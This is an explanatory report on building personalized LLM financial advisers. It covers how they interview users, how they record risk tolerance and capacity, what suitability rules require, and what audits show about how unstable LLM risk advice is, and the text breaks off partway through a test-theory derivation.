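# Personalizing AI financial advisers from what users say they want: effects on decision quality

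## What a personalized financial adviser is, and what counts as a better decision

A personalized financial adviser is a chat program built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to answer in ordinary language, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It reads a profile of the user before answering and is instructed to fit its advice to that profile, instead of relying on the question alone.

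A saver asks where to invest $50 now and $25 a month from then on. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Vereckey, gives almost exactly this question as typical of what people type. A reasonable general answer is a cheap fund holding shares in many companies, and if the saver is 27 and wants the money for retirement, that answer suits her. If she also owes $3,000 on a credit card at 24% interest, the $25 should go to the card, because each dollar repaid saves her 24 cents a year for certain and no fund can promise that. If she has no debt but needs the money for a car in 18 months, a savings account is better, since shares could be down by a third when she wants to buy. And if she is saving for retirement but would sell everything after the first bad month, a less risky mix that she would stick with would probably serve her better.

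In research that Vereckey describes, Choukhmane and colleagues wrote fuller prompts for comparison. These asked the same question but also gave the person's age, job status, income and savings balances, along with assumptions about life expectancy, retirement age and taxes. Few users volunteer all of this information, so a personalized adviser has to ask for it.

Personalization starts with preference elicitation, which means finding out, through questions or from behaviour, what a user wants from their money and what risk they accept. This information is stored in a user profile, which the adviser reads before giving advice. The user makes a decision, which may or may not follow the advice, and then forms an opinion of the adviser. This opinion is called perceived quality and includes ratings of trust, usefulness and satisfaction.

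Any link can fail while the others hold, so a builder who measures only one learns very little about the rest. If the saver mentions the car and the profile records "long-term growth", that is a failure of elicitation accuracy, the share of a user's true preferences that the profile records correctly. Even with a correct profile, the model may recommend its usual stock fund, and the saver may ignore good advice. She may also follow poor advice and rate the adviser highly because the chat was pleasant.

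### Stocks, bonds and two kinds of risk

A stock is a share of ownership in a company. A bond is a loan to a company or government, which pays interest and returns the money on a set date. Stocks have earned more than bonds over long periods but have fallen much further in bad years. Shares of large US companies lost about 37% in 2008. Diversification means spreading money over many holdings so that no single failure does much damage. In a fund with equal amounts in 500 companies, one bankruptcy costs 0.2% of the fund's value. Diversification helps little when the whole market drops.

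The stock share is the percentage of a person's investments held in stocks, and it largely determines how much the total value rises and falls. If someone has $10,000 with 60% in stocks and the rest in bonds, a 30% fall in stocks loses them $1,800, assuming the bonds hold their value. With a stock share of 20%, the loss is $600. After the larger loss, stocks make up only 51% of what is left. Returning to 60%, known as rebalancing, means buying more stocks just after they have fallen.

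How much of this risk a person should take on depends on their risk tolerance and risk capacity, which are often confused in everyday talk. Risk tolerance is how much financial risk someone is willing to take. Risk capacity is how much loss their circumstances allow, regardless of willingness. A 31-year-old who is calm about market falls but has $40,000 set aside for a house deposit due next spring has high tolerance and low capacity, because a repeat of 2008 would take $14,800 of the deposit and they could no longer buy the house. A retired teacher whose pension covers every bill, and who expects to leave $300,000 to her children, has high capacity but low tolerance if she cannot bear to see the balance drop.

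A common cautious practice is to go by the lower of risk tolerance and risk capacity, but the reason differs between these two cases. Capacity has to set the limit for the house buyer, because staying calm would not replace the missing $14,800. The teacher could afford more risk, and an adviser may fairly tell her so, but it is her money and she is the one who would worry. A profile with a single field labelled "risk" cannot represent either case because it cannot record tolerance and capacity separately.

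### From human advisers to chatbots

Human advisers have long done this work by interviewing clients. In the US many charge around 1% of the client's assets a year, and some turn small accounts away. Around 2010 companies such as Betterment and Wealthfront began to offer robo-advisers, which replaced the interview with a short questionnaire. The program turns the answers into a risk score, uses the score to select a ready-made portfolio and rebalances it automatically, typically for about 0.25% a year. Identical answers lead to an identical portfolio, which makes the system easy to audit, but it can't take into account an answer that its designers did not foresee. With LLM chat, which reached the public with ChatGPT in late 2022, users can say whatever they like, but the system is harder to audit because no fixed table links what they say to what they get back. ChatGPT and Claude now have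 finance features.

The most reliable US figure for how many people ask AI about money comes from a survey Gallup ran with the financial firm Edward Jones. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so 13 or 14% of all adults had used AI for it. *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (Commercial Record, 2026) reports that the survey questioned a random sample of 5,075 adults aged 21 and over, drawn from a probability-based panel, in March and April 2026.

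Other surveys found higher use. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) found that 25% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in March had used AI for their finances, including those who had just researched a financial topic. Only 5% had made a specific investment based on what they learned. TD Bank's survey of 2,500 consumers, covered in American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*, found that 55% had asked an LLM for financial advice, up from 10% a year earlier. That figure is hard to believe for the whole population. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that about half of adults had ever used a chatbot, so practically all of them would need to have asked about money.

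British figures need similar care. Yonder, a polling firm, surveyed over 5,000 people for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator. According to mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers*, 29% of those who had shopped for pensions and investments in the past year had used AI. But Marchant (2026), in *FCA*, suggests that these shoppers were about 5% of the sample. That is about 250 people, so the 29% figure has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way. The FCA also ran its own survey of 666 people in July 2026, and its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. Everyone surveyed was aged 18 to 40 and either owned investments or was considering them, so the result can't be generalized to the public.

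In Kemp's figures, 21% of financially stressed Americans who sought guidance had used AI, against 15% of those whom Gallup classed as financially fulfilled. Only 14% of the stressed group had access to a human adviser, against 60% of the fulfilled group. Cost is one reason, as Morga (2026) notes in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* that it often deters younger adults from hiring an adviser. Users of AI advice therefore lean slightly towards people whom a bad answer would harm most.

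### What suitability rules ask, and of whom

Suitability is the requirement that advice fit the client's goals, circumstances and attitude to risk. In the EU, it comes from Article 25 of MiFID II, the investment services directive. A firm that gives investment advice must find out what the client knows about investing, their financial situation, including their ability to bear losses, and their objectives, including their risk tolerance. It may recommend only what suits them on that basis. The law thus separates capacity for loss from risk tolerance. After leaving the EU, the UK kept the same structure in the FCA's conduct rules. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

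US rules differ for brokers and investment advisers. Since 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has required a broker's recommendations to be in the customer's best interest, given an investment profile that includes the customer's age, other investments, tax status, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the client's interests first.

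Whether any of this applies to a general chatbot depends largely on how personal its advice is. EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about particular financial instruments that a firm presents as suitable for the client or bases on the client's circumstances. "Given your debts, buy this fund" meets that definition if a firm is giving investment advice, while "People your age often hold 70% in stocks" is generic and normally does not. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters need not register as advisers. A general chatbot does not fit these categories well, because its maker does not offer it as an adviser, yet a user who types in enough detail can get a reply that looks personal. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* describes regulators in several jurisdictions working on that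 boundary at the same time.

The FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as unregulated on the ground that nobody set them up to help consumers with financial decisions, but considers that a tool "deployed specifically to provide financial advice" would probably fall within its remit. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the conclusion about general chatbots "deserves serious scrutiny". The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned, came out in July 2026 and left the regulatory boundary unchanged for the time being. It recommended that the FCA examine within three to six months what general-purpose models are doing outside the rules (Skadden, *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, 2026).

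Since then the FCA has worked within its existing powers, and Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that it will not press for a change in the law. In an October speech Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, asked chatbot makers for clear disclaimers, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In November the FCA addressed companies building AI agents, programs that can carry out transactions for a user. Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026) reports that companies cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling themselves technology providers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that a product that starts by displaying information can also need authorisation later, when its maker adds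 functions, and that a regulated firm stays responsible for its obligations even if another company supplies the technology.

In the UK, anyone who builds a program that interviews people about their finances to recommend investments is very likely building a regulated product. ChatGPT's regulatory status is less clear, and users may not know the difference. In the FCA survey of younger investors, 44% believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected access to the UK's compensation scheme or ombudsman if AI advice went wrong.

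### Four standards for judging a decision

Suitability applies to the advice, whereas decision quality is how well the user's final choice after receiving it fits their interests by a stated standard. Researchers can choose from at least four standards, and a result can depend on which one they use.

One measure of a better decision is agreement with an expert. A professional ranks the options for a given profile, and the user's choice scores well if it is near the top. Researchers have used this for choices among individual stocks. It is easy to run and gives a clear number, but the number depends on the expert's opinions, and two competent experts may rank the same stocks differently. The score can also mislead. Suppose the expert orders five stocks A to E, and the score is the rank correlation with the user's order, which runs from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one. A user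 who swaps A and B scores 0.9, and so does a user who swaps D and E, although only the first swap changes which stock the user buys.

Economic theory offers a standard that needs no expert. The life-cycle model treats a person as wanting a steady standard of living, and so as saving while at work and spending in retirement. In the simplest version, which Robert Merton published in 1969, the best stock share is

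stock share = μ / (γ × σ²)

where μ is the extra yearly return expected from stocks over a safe account, σ is how much that return varies from year to year, and γ is the person's aversion to risk. With μ at 4%, σ at 18% and γ at 3, the answer is 41%. The percentage applies to total wealth, including future pay, which for most people behaves more like a bond than a stock. A 27-year-old with $20,000 saved and future earnings worth $600,000 today should have about $255,000 in stocks on this reckoning. She doesn't have it, so all her savings go in. At 60, with $500,000 saved and $100,000 still to earn, the stock share of her savings comes to 49%.

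The weak point is γ, because raising it from 3 to 5 lowers the 41% to 25%. Nobody can get a person's γ from a form, so the interview is supposed to find it out. Fuller models, such as the one Choukhmane and colleagues used to simulate people following AI advice over a lifetime, add job loss and taxes, but each addition requires further assumptions. Choukhmane told Vereckey that AI financial advice still has no clear benchmarks.

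A decision is much less open to dispute as a bad one when the person picks what economists call a dominated option, which is worse in every respect than another on offer. Suppose two funds track the same index, and one charges 0.05% a year while the other charges 0.75%. If the index returns 6% a year, $10,000 grows over 30 years to about $56,600 in the first and $46,400 in the second. The first fund is the better buy whatever the investor's attitude to risk, unless the second comes with some service the first lacks. But most financial decisions, such as whether to hold 40% or 80% in stocks, don't have a dominated option. A test built only on dominated options also cannot show whether personalizing the advice helped, because the right answer is the same for everybody.

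The remaining standard is the person's own considered preferences, meaning what they would choose with the facts and time to think. A tester might show the saver what a bad year would do to her balance, let her revise her choice, and ask again a few weeks later. This standard comes closest to what personalization is for. It is also the least firmly grounded, because people's answers shift, and an adviser that has spent ten minutes talking with someone about risk may have shaped the preferences the tester then uses to judge it. Consistent preferences also don't protect people with a low capacity for loss, such as the house buyer, who may want 100% in stocks every time the tester asks.

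The same choice can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose the 27-year-old puts 40% of her retirement savings in a low-fee index fund and the rest in the best savings account she can find. By the formula above, she is far too cautious. An expert who favors the old rule of holding 100 minus your age in stocks would also want her to hold more, 73%. But she has avoided any dominated option, and her choice fits her own preferences if she would make it again next month with the facts in front of her.

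The list leaves out how the investment performs afterwards because returns vary too much to be a practical test of an adviser. Suppose one adviser's portfolios are better by an average of one percentage point a year, and the yearly gap between its results and a rival's has a standard deviation of ten points, which is ordinary. The worse adviser will still do better in about 46 years out of 100, and telling the two apart with the usual statistical confidence would take about 400 years of returns. Recruiting more users does not solve this, because a thousand people who invest in the same year all experience the same market. If stocks rise, whichever adviser recommended more of them will seem wise, even to the house buyer who should not have owned any.

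## Interviewing the client and writing the profile

Most chatbots answer the user's questions, but a personalized adviser has to ask its own before it can advise. Researchers call this design "system ask, user respond". Yongfeng Zhang and colleagues introduced the name in 2018 for shopping, where a program might ask about brand and screen size before showing the user any phones.

Money is a harder subject for such an interview. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) points out that earlier studies assumed people could state their preferences accurately when a program asked. That assumption is reasonable for a question like "do you like horror movies?", but someone who has never owned a stock may not know how much loss they could tolerate, or even what the question means. The program then has to explain as well as ask, and infer a preference from several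 uncertain answers.

### From the first question to the profile

The builder starts by listing the target preferences, the items the interview has to settle. For investment advice, a workable list covers what the money is for and when the user needs it, debts and their interest rates, emergency savings, income, investing experience, risk tolerance, and anything the user refuses to own. Each item needs a test for when it is settled. For example, the test for the date could require an answer as specific as "not before 2050" rather than "long term."

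The model then asks about one item in everyday words. After each reply, the model is asked in a separate request to mark every item on the list as settled, unclear or missing. The next question follows up an unclear answer or asks about a missing item. A single reply often settles several items, so this check keeps the adviser from asking for something the user has already said. Because some users will leave early, the items that could change the advice most should come first. The date someone needs the money can move a sensible stock share from 90% to zero, while a wish to avoid tobacco companies hardly changes it.

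The interview ends when every item is settled, when the user wants to stop, or at a fixed limit of perhaps a dozen questions. The model then summarizes the conversation into the user profile, marks any unsettled items "unknown", and reads the profile back to the user for correction.

Suppose a 34-year-old nurse asks what to do with the $12,000 in her checking account. The adviser asks what the money is for, and she says, "Long-term growth, I guess." It asks whether she will need any of it in the next five years. "Well, my car lease ends in a year and a half, so maybe $7,000 for a car." Does she have other savings, or debts? "No, that's everything. There's a student loan, $180 a month." The adviser asks for the interest rate, which she would have to look up, and whether her income is steady, which it is. Then it asks what she would do if $5,000 of long-term money fell to $3,500 within a few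 months. "Leave it alone. I think. I've never invested." The adviser reads its summary back, and she confirms the car. The profile might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Car | About $7,000 in 18 months | Her words, confirmed |
| Long-term investing | Up to $5,000; date unknown | Her words; she gave no date |
| Emergency savings | None apart from this money | Her words |
| Debt | Student loan, $180 a month; interest rate unknown | Her words; she would have to look up the rate |
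| Income | Steady; amount unknown | Her words; the adviser did not ask the amount |
| Experience | None | Her words |
| Risk capacity | Low for the whole $12,000 | Inferred from the car and the lack of other savings |
| Risk tolerance | Would probably hold after a 30% fall; unsettled | Her words, with some doubt |
| Exclusions | Unknown | The adviser did not ask |

An adviser that stopped at her first answer might have put all $12,000 into a stock fund. If the market then fell by a third before the lease ended, she would have $8,000, and paying for the car would leave her with $1,000.

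A profile can also be a paragraph of prose, which has more room for nuance, but fields are easier to check because a program can find every "unknown" and a tester can compare each entry with the truth. It makes sense to keep both, along with the transcript in case someone later disputes an entry.

The "unknown" entries matter because a model may favor a certain level of risk by default. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave investor questionnaires to GPT, Gemini and Llama. Gemini came out as a moderate risk taker, Llama as more conservative and GPT as moderately aggressive. Assigning the models a risk tolerance, an age, a level of wealth or a lack of experience changed their scores, so they did respond to a profile. Where an entry is unknown, though, the advice may reflect the model's default, and two users with the same blank could get different advice because they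 use different products.

### What each source of information reveals

An AI adviser can fill in a client's profile from an interview, a fixed questionnaire given to everyone, information saved from earlier chats, or linked bank accounts.

| Source | Reveals | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questionnaire | Answers to the same items from everyone, in a form that allows comparison | Anything its designers left out |
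| Free conversation | Purposes, family obligations and doubts, in the user's own words | Whatever neither side brings up |
| Remembered chats | Goals that the user mentioned in passing, perhaps months ago | Whether those goals still hold |
| Linked accounts | Income, spending, balances and some debts | Purposes, willingness to take risk, and money held elsewhere |

The best-known questionnaire on risk is the 13-item scale that Grable and Lytton published in 1999. According to *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), each item offers two to four choices, each worth a number of points. One item asks how your best friend would describe you as a risk taker, with choices ranging from "a real gambler" to "a real risk avoider". This is a decent question about risk tolerance, but the nurse could answer all 13 items without mentioning her car.

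Bank records, by contrast, would show her steady pay, loan payments and lack of other savings, which is most of what an adviser needs to judge her risk capacity. They can't show how willing she is to take risk. Someone who has kept everything in cash for ten years may dread losses or may never have got round to opening an investment account, and the transactions would look the same. Even a record of investments is weak evidence of willingness, since many people hold whatever fund their employer's retirement plan put them in.

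### What ChatGPT and Claude collect and remember

Both companies began linking bank accounts to their chatbots in 2026. OpenAI opened a preview to US Pro subscribers on May 15 and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan in June, according to its *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, now lists free users as well. Users link accounts through Plaid, a service that connects apps to banks, and can separately link their credit report from Experian, a credit bureau. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but can't see full account numbers or move money.

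The feature also keeps "financial memories", facts users tell it about their money. OpenAI's examples include saving for a car early next year, owing a loan to one's parents, splitting the rent with a partner and wanting to keep a minimum amount in checking. Bank records miss facts like these. But the help page describes users volunteering them, whereas an interview would work through a list. If a user doesn't think to mention the car, the feature will have no memory of it.

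Users have to delete their data in several steps. If a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but account details in earlier conversations remain until the user deletes those conversations. Financial memories have a separate delete control. A builder who copies this arrangement risks keeping a stale profile. If the user has bought the car but the memory remains, the adviser may keep recommending a savings account for money that she could now invest. Dating every entry and asking the user about old ones would prevent this. Temporary chats neither read the linked accounts nor create memories. The user's general ChatGPT setting determines whether OpenAI trains its models on finance conversations.

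OpenAI's launch page shows what linking accounts adds by comparing two answers to the same question. When a user asks for a plan to save a little more over the next few months, ChatGPT without linked accounts gives general tips, such as canceling subscriptions. With linked accounts, it sets monthly caps based on her actual spending, including $450 for dining and $300 for shopping, and estimates a total saving of about $705 a month. The spending figures on the same page don't support that total. The user spent about $1,620 on dining between February 1 and May 9, or roughly $500 a month, so the cap would save about $50 a month, not the $200 assumed in the plan. By the same calculation, the whole plan would save about $300 a month. A user could easily miss the error because the surrounding numbers come from her own accounts.

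Claude's version is narrower. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) announced a US test version on November 5 for Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers. It also connects through Plaid and is read-only. Claude can see the bank's name, each account's name, type and last four digits, balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions. It can't see investment holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, adds that it can't see individual retirement accounts or the user's mortgage rate either. A user with $2,000 in checking and $300,000 in a retirement account would therefore appear to have only $2,000.

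Anthropic says the feature isn't designed to give investment advice, which fits these gaps. The company doesn't train its models on conversations in the finance section of the app. The user's ordinary privacy settings cover anything they tell Claude elsewhere. Users can unlink an account at any time, after which Claude can no longer access its data. The details of how Anthropic keeps data are in its help pages rather than the announcement. Claude also has a general memory, which since August has covered both chats and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks. Bonifacic (2026), in *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*, reports that at the same time users gained more control over what it saves.

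Linked data can be incomplete or wrong even when the connection works. According to OpenAI, some banks share balances but not interest rates or due dates. A spending total may also wrongly count transfers and credit card payments, so a user who buys $800 of groceries by card and then pays the card bill could appear to have spent $1,600. An adviser should therefore confirm the few figures that matter most.

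### Turning words into a risk score

Many advisers reduce all this to a number or a risk class, such as "moderate". An LLM can give a score directly from a description of the client, instead of adding up points as a robo-adviser does.

In *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?*, Hens and Nordlie (2024) tested direct scoring when it was new. In autumn 2023 they gave ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard ten short client descriptions, 16 times each, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Between 47 and 49 bankers at one Swiss bank had rated each client. ChatGPT's average rating differed significantly from the bankers' for four clients, and Bard's for two. Ratings varied far more between bankers than either chatbot's did from week to week, and the bankers gave two clients every rating from 1 to 5.

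To see what the differences would cost, Hens and Nordlie turned each rating into a stock share, from 0% for a rating of 1 to 100% for a rating of 5. They assumed that the bankers were right on average and worked out how averse to risk each client must be for the bankers' share to be best. This is Merton's formula run backwards. The yearly cost of a wrong rating is then

cost = ½ × γ × σ² × (error in stock share)²

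where γ and σ mean the same as in Merton's formula and σ is 20%. For a client whom the bankers rate 3, the right share is 50% and γ comes to 2.5. A chatbot rating of 4 costs that client 0.31% a year, and a rating of 5 costs 1.25%, four times as much for twice the error. The median cost was 0.11% for ChatGPT and 0.12% for Bard, which is small beside the 1% or so that Swiss private banking clients pay for advice. But one of Bard's ratings would have cost 3.12%, and a client has only one profile, so a good median is little comfort to the person who gets the bad one.

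A larger test came in 2025. Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, wrote 1,720 artificial profiles, each with 16 features, and had a range of models score them. They compared the results with a points formula of their own, which adds up five groups of features:

risk score = stability + strategy + liquidity + market exposure + dependence on investments

For instance, being under 30 adds 2 points, and having debts above 40% of assets subtracts 2. A user with a total of up to 5 counts as conservative, 6 to 15 as moderate, and 16 or more as aggressive.

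The formula has the same fault as the single "risk" field, because it adds tolerance and capacity together. A horizon of more than 15 years earns 2 points and a short one earns none. A well-paid 28-year-old who scores 25 and then decides to buy a house next spring would drop to 23 and still be rated "aggressive", though she should have none of the deposit in stocks. Willingness also counts for little, since a conservative strategy scores only 3 points lower than an aggressive one.

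The formula is still a useful check on the models. All eight models for which Chawla and colleagues report averages gave the conservative profiles risk scores that were too high. The ideal score for these profiles was −5, but GPT-4o averaged about 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 5. The smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 7.7 and Mistral small 6.5, which would put a typical cautious client in the moderate class. For the aggressive profiles, every model came within about one point of the ideal. Part of the gap for the conservative profiles may arise because the study used a single ideal score for every profile in a class, including those near its upper edge.

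Differences between countries were much smaller. Chawla and colleagues gave each profile a name typical of one of ten countries, and they highlight that GPT-4o assigned higher scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles. This was true of moderate profiles, where both groups averaged about 12.3, compared with 10.7 for Chinese profiles. But among aggressive profiles, Nigerian ones had the lowest average of the ten countries, so the scores seem to vary with the name, which they shouldn't, but not in a consistent direction. Llama and DeepSeek leaned in opposite directions on gender when they sorted people into risk classes. All of these models are now well out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is easy to repeat by changing only the name and checking whether the score changes.

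It is safer to have the LLM extract the facts from the conversation and ordinary code add up the points. The score is then as easy to audit as a robo-adviser's, and the user's name can't change the total if the extracted facts are the same.

Some researchers want more detail than one number can hold. Li, Gu and Ding (2025), in *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender*, describe a system that turns dialogue into a risk vector, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 for qualities such as risk appetite, expected return and tolerance of ups and downs. The LLM first converts the conversation so far into a long list of numbers, h, that represents its meaning. A further layer, whose weights W and b come from training, produces the vector:

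r = sigmoid(W × h + b)

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that −2 becomes 0.12 and 0 becomes 0.5. If the user later says "I prefer safer assets this month", the system converts the remark into an adjustment and adds it to r. A second program, which learns by trial and error in a simulated market, then chooses the portfolio. Its reward rises with returns, falls with risk and includes a bonus when the portfolio matches r.

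The vector separates qualities that a single class would merge, and it can change during a conversation. But it cannot represent a missing answer, so a 0.5 for risk appetite could mean that the user is moderate or that nobody asked. The evaluation also does not test the interview itself. The training dialogues were partly simulated and supplemented with LLM-generated examples, and the results come from a simulated set of investments. Li and colleagues report a "user alignment score" of 0.89, which measures how well portfolios fit the preferences that the LLM extracted. If the LLM had misread a cautious user as a bold one, a risky portfolio would score well. Testing the vector against the user's own view would require real clients to check it or to make choices that could be compared with it.

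### How interviews go wrong, and the repairs

Even an interview that covers every item records some preferences wrongly, most often because the user misunderstands a term. Someone who says she is comfortable with volatility, and later asks for an investment that never falls in value, has probably misunderstood the word. Asking "do you understand?" rarely helps, because people say yes. The adviser should restate the question in dollars, for example by asking whether she could leave a $10,000 investment alone after it dropped to $7,000, and replace her earlier answer with the new one.

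Two profile entries contradict each other when they can't both be true of the same money, like the nurse's entries for long-term growth and for her car. The adviser should show the user both statements and ask which one holds, or whether they concern separate sums. It shouldn't average them, because if one answer points to 100% in stocks and the other to none, a 50% share fits neither. The nurse's entries did concern separate sums, and giving each its own line in the profile removed the contradiction.

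Some users have no settled preference. They say "whatever you think", or they accept a risk described as a possible gain but refuse the same risk described as a possible loss. More questions of the same kind will only produce more guesses, so it is better for the adviser to show what a good year and a bad year would do to the user's own balance, let them choose, and record a range if they still hesitate. The adviser can then look for a recommendation that is reasonable across that range and ask again another day, since answers can change between conversations.

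Sometimes the model records a preference that the user never expressed. In the Swiss comparison, Hens and Nordlie found that Bard described an engineering student as willing to invest in stocks and cryptocurrencies, and credited a client with a "stable income", when the descriptions said neither. An invented entry is hard to spot because it usually sounds plausible for someone of that age and job. The fix is to require a quotation from the user for every stated preference and have a program confirm that the words appear in the transcript. Entries that fail this check go back to "unknown", and inferences are labeled, as the nurse's risk capacity is. The check won't catch a real quotation that the model has misinterpreted, so the user should see the profile too.

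The model may also stop too early, particularly when the user's first message sounds complete. One clear sign is a profile that still has blanks after two or three questions. It is worse when the model has marked a vague answer as settled, because then nothing looks missing. Program code should decide when the interview ends, using the builder's tests for each item, so that the model can't skip the remaining items and go straight to its advice. To find out whether a remaining blank matters, the builder can fill it with each plausible value in turn and run the adviser on every version. If the nurse's student loan has a 4% interest rate, it is sensible for her to keep cash for the car and for emergencies, and early repayment can wait. At 11%, she has to weigh paying some of the loan off early against both. The recommendation depends on the rate, which she could find in two minutes, so the adviser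 should ask her to look it up before it advises.

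## Checking whether the client's answers are reliable

A client's profile can match the transcript exactly and still misstate what she wants, because she might answer differently next month. The nurse said she would leave her investments alone after a 30% fall, then added "I think". If the adviser asked her again in the spring, she might say she would sell, even if her job, savings and plans had not changed.

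Researchers check whether answers are reliable by asking the same people the same question twice. The correlation between the two sets of answers is the question's retest reliability. A correlation of 1 means that people rank in the same order both times, while 0 means that their first answers don't help predict their second.

### How often the answer changes

The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 which of four statements came closest to the financial risk they were willing to take, from substantial risk for substantial returns down to no risk at all. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared the answers from the 3,712 households in which the same person responded both times. They found that 41% chose a different statement the second time and that the correlation between the two answers was 0.47. Most of those who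 changed their answer moved one step, while 7.5% of the whole group moved two or more.

The 2008 crash came between the two interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason. But the average answer hardly moved, from 1.72 to 1.83 on the four-point scale, which rules out a general drop in willingness to take risks. A laboratory study with no crash between its two rounds had similar results. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, used 39 measures of risk taking on people in Basel and Berlin, and some participants took them again six months later. One item asked people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. Among the 171 people whose repeated ratings Bakshi and colleagues use, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% changed their rating by two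 points or more.

Both figures are ordinary for this kind of question. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Questions about a person's own attitude to risk had an average reliability of 0.61. Behavioural measures, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon, averaged only 0.25, so replacing the question with a game will probably make the measurement less reliable. The measures also agreed poorly with one another (average correlation 0.17), so two advisers who measure risk tolerance in different ways may rank the same clients quite differently.

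### One household, two recommendations

Bakshi and colleagues tested how a changed answer affects the advice by drawing 800 households from the US panel and writing two prompts for each. Both prompts gave the household's 2007 age, education, income, net worth and financial assets, but one included the 2007 answer to the risk question and the other the 2009 answer. A sample profile describes a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, an income of $43,000 and $37,000 in financial assets, who would take average risks for average returns. The model had to reply with only the percentage of those assets to hold in stocks.

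Seven models from five companies answered the prompts in October 2026. For the first 200 households, the researchers sent every prompt twice to see how much the advice varied on its own. They define the "swing" as the average change, in percentage points, in the recommended stock share between a person's two answers.

| Model | Swing, all households | Swing when the answer changed | Same prompt sent twice |
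|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The figures in the first column are lower than those in the second because more than half of the households gave the same answer twice, and their advice barely changed. For the 46-year-old, a 30-point swing would move about $11,000 of the $37,000 into or out of stocks. She would not see on the screen that choosing the neighbouring statement makes this difference.

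The result changed little when Bakshi and colleagues reworded the prompt three ways, including an instruction to act in the client's best interest, or when they set the models' randomness to zero. The six-month ratings from Basel and Berlin moved the advice by 11 to 18 points, so the crash does not explain the result either. It occurs because the models rely on stated risk tolerance far more than on anything else in the profile. When the researchers gave 100 other households every rating from 0 to 10 in turn, the advice at 10 was 48 to 72 points above the advice at 0. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not recommend stocks to any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth.

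A low swing alone does not make an adviser good, since one that told everybody to hold 50% in stocks would have a swing of zero. So the audit also reports the spread, which is the standard deviation of the advice across different people. The swing was 43% to 52% of the spread, meaning that the advice the same person got on two occasions differed by about half as much as advice typically varies between people.

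Young clients get the least stable advice. The average swing was 20 points for those under 40 and 10 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answer more often (53% against 34%), which fits Bagaïni and colleagues' finding that stated attitudes to risk are steadiest in middle age. The models also moved their advice further for each step a young client's answer changed, because they limited older clients' stock share even when those clients wanted a lot of risk. Poorer households had larger swings than richer ones, 17 points against 11, but they were also younger. With age, income and education held fixed, the link with wealth was too small to distinguish from zero. The audit left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so we can't draw conclusions from it about the poorest savers.

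Bakshi and colleagues saw only recommendations, so they did not measure harm. How much a swing harms a client depends on how much of it reaches her portfolio and which of her two answers was closer to what she wanted. They also do not claim that LLMs do worse than human advisers, who respond to the same unreliable answers.

### How much the advice should move

Some movement is right, because the answer does carry information. Classical test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with error in exam scores and questionnaires, gives a way to work out how much. It treats an answer x as the sum of a true attitude t and noise e:

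x = t + e

The noise covers mood, a hasty reading of the question, or whatever the client saw on the news that morning. If it is unrelated from one occasion to the next, the only thing a person's two answers share is t. The retest correlation, written ρ, then equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes:

ρ = var(t) / var(x)

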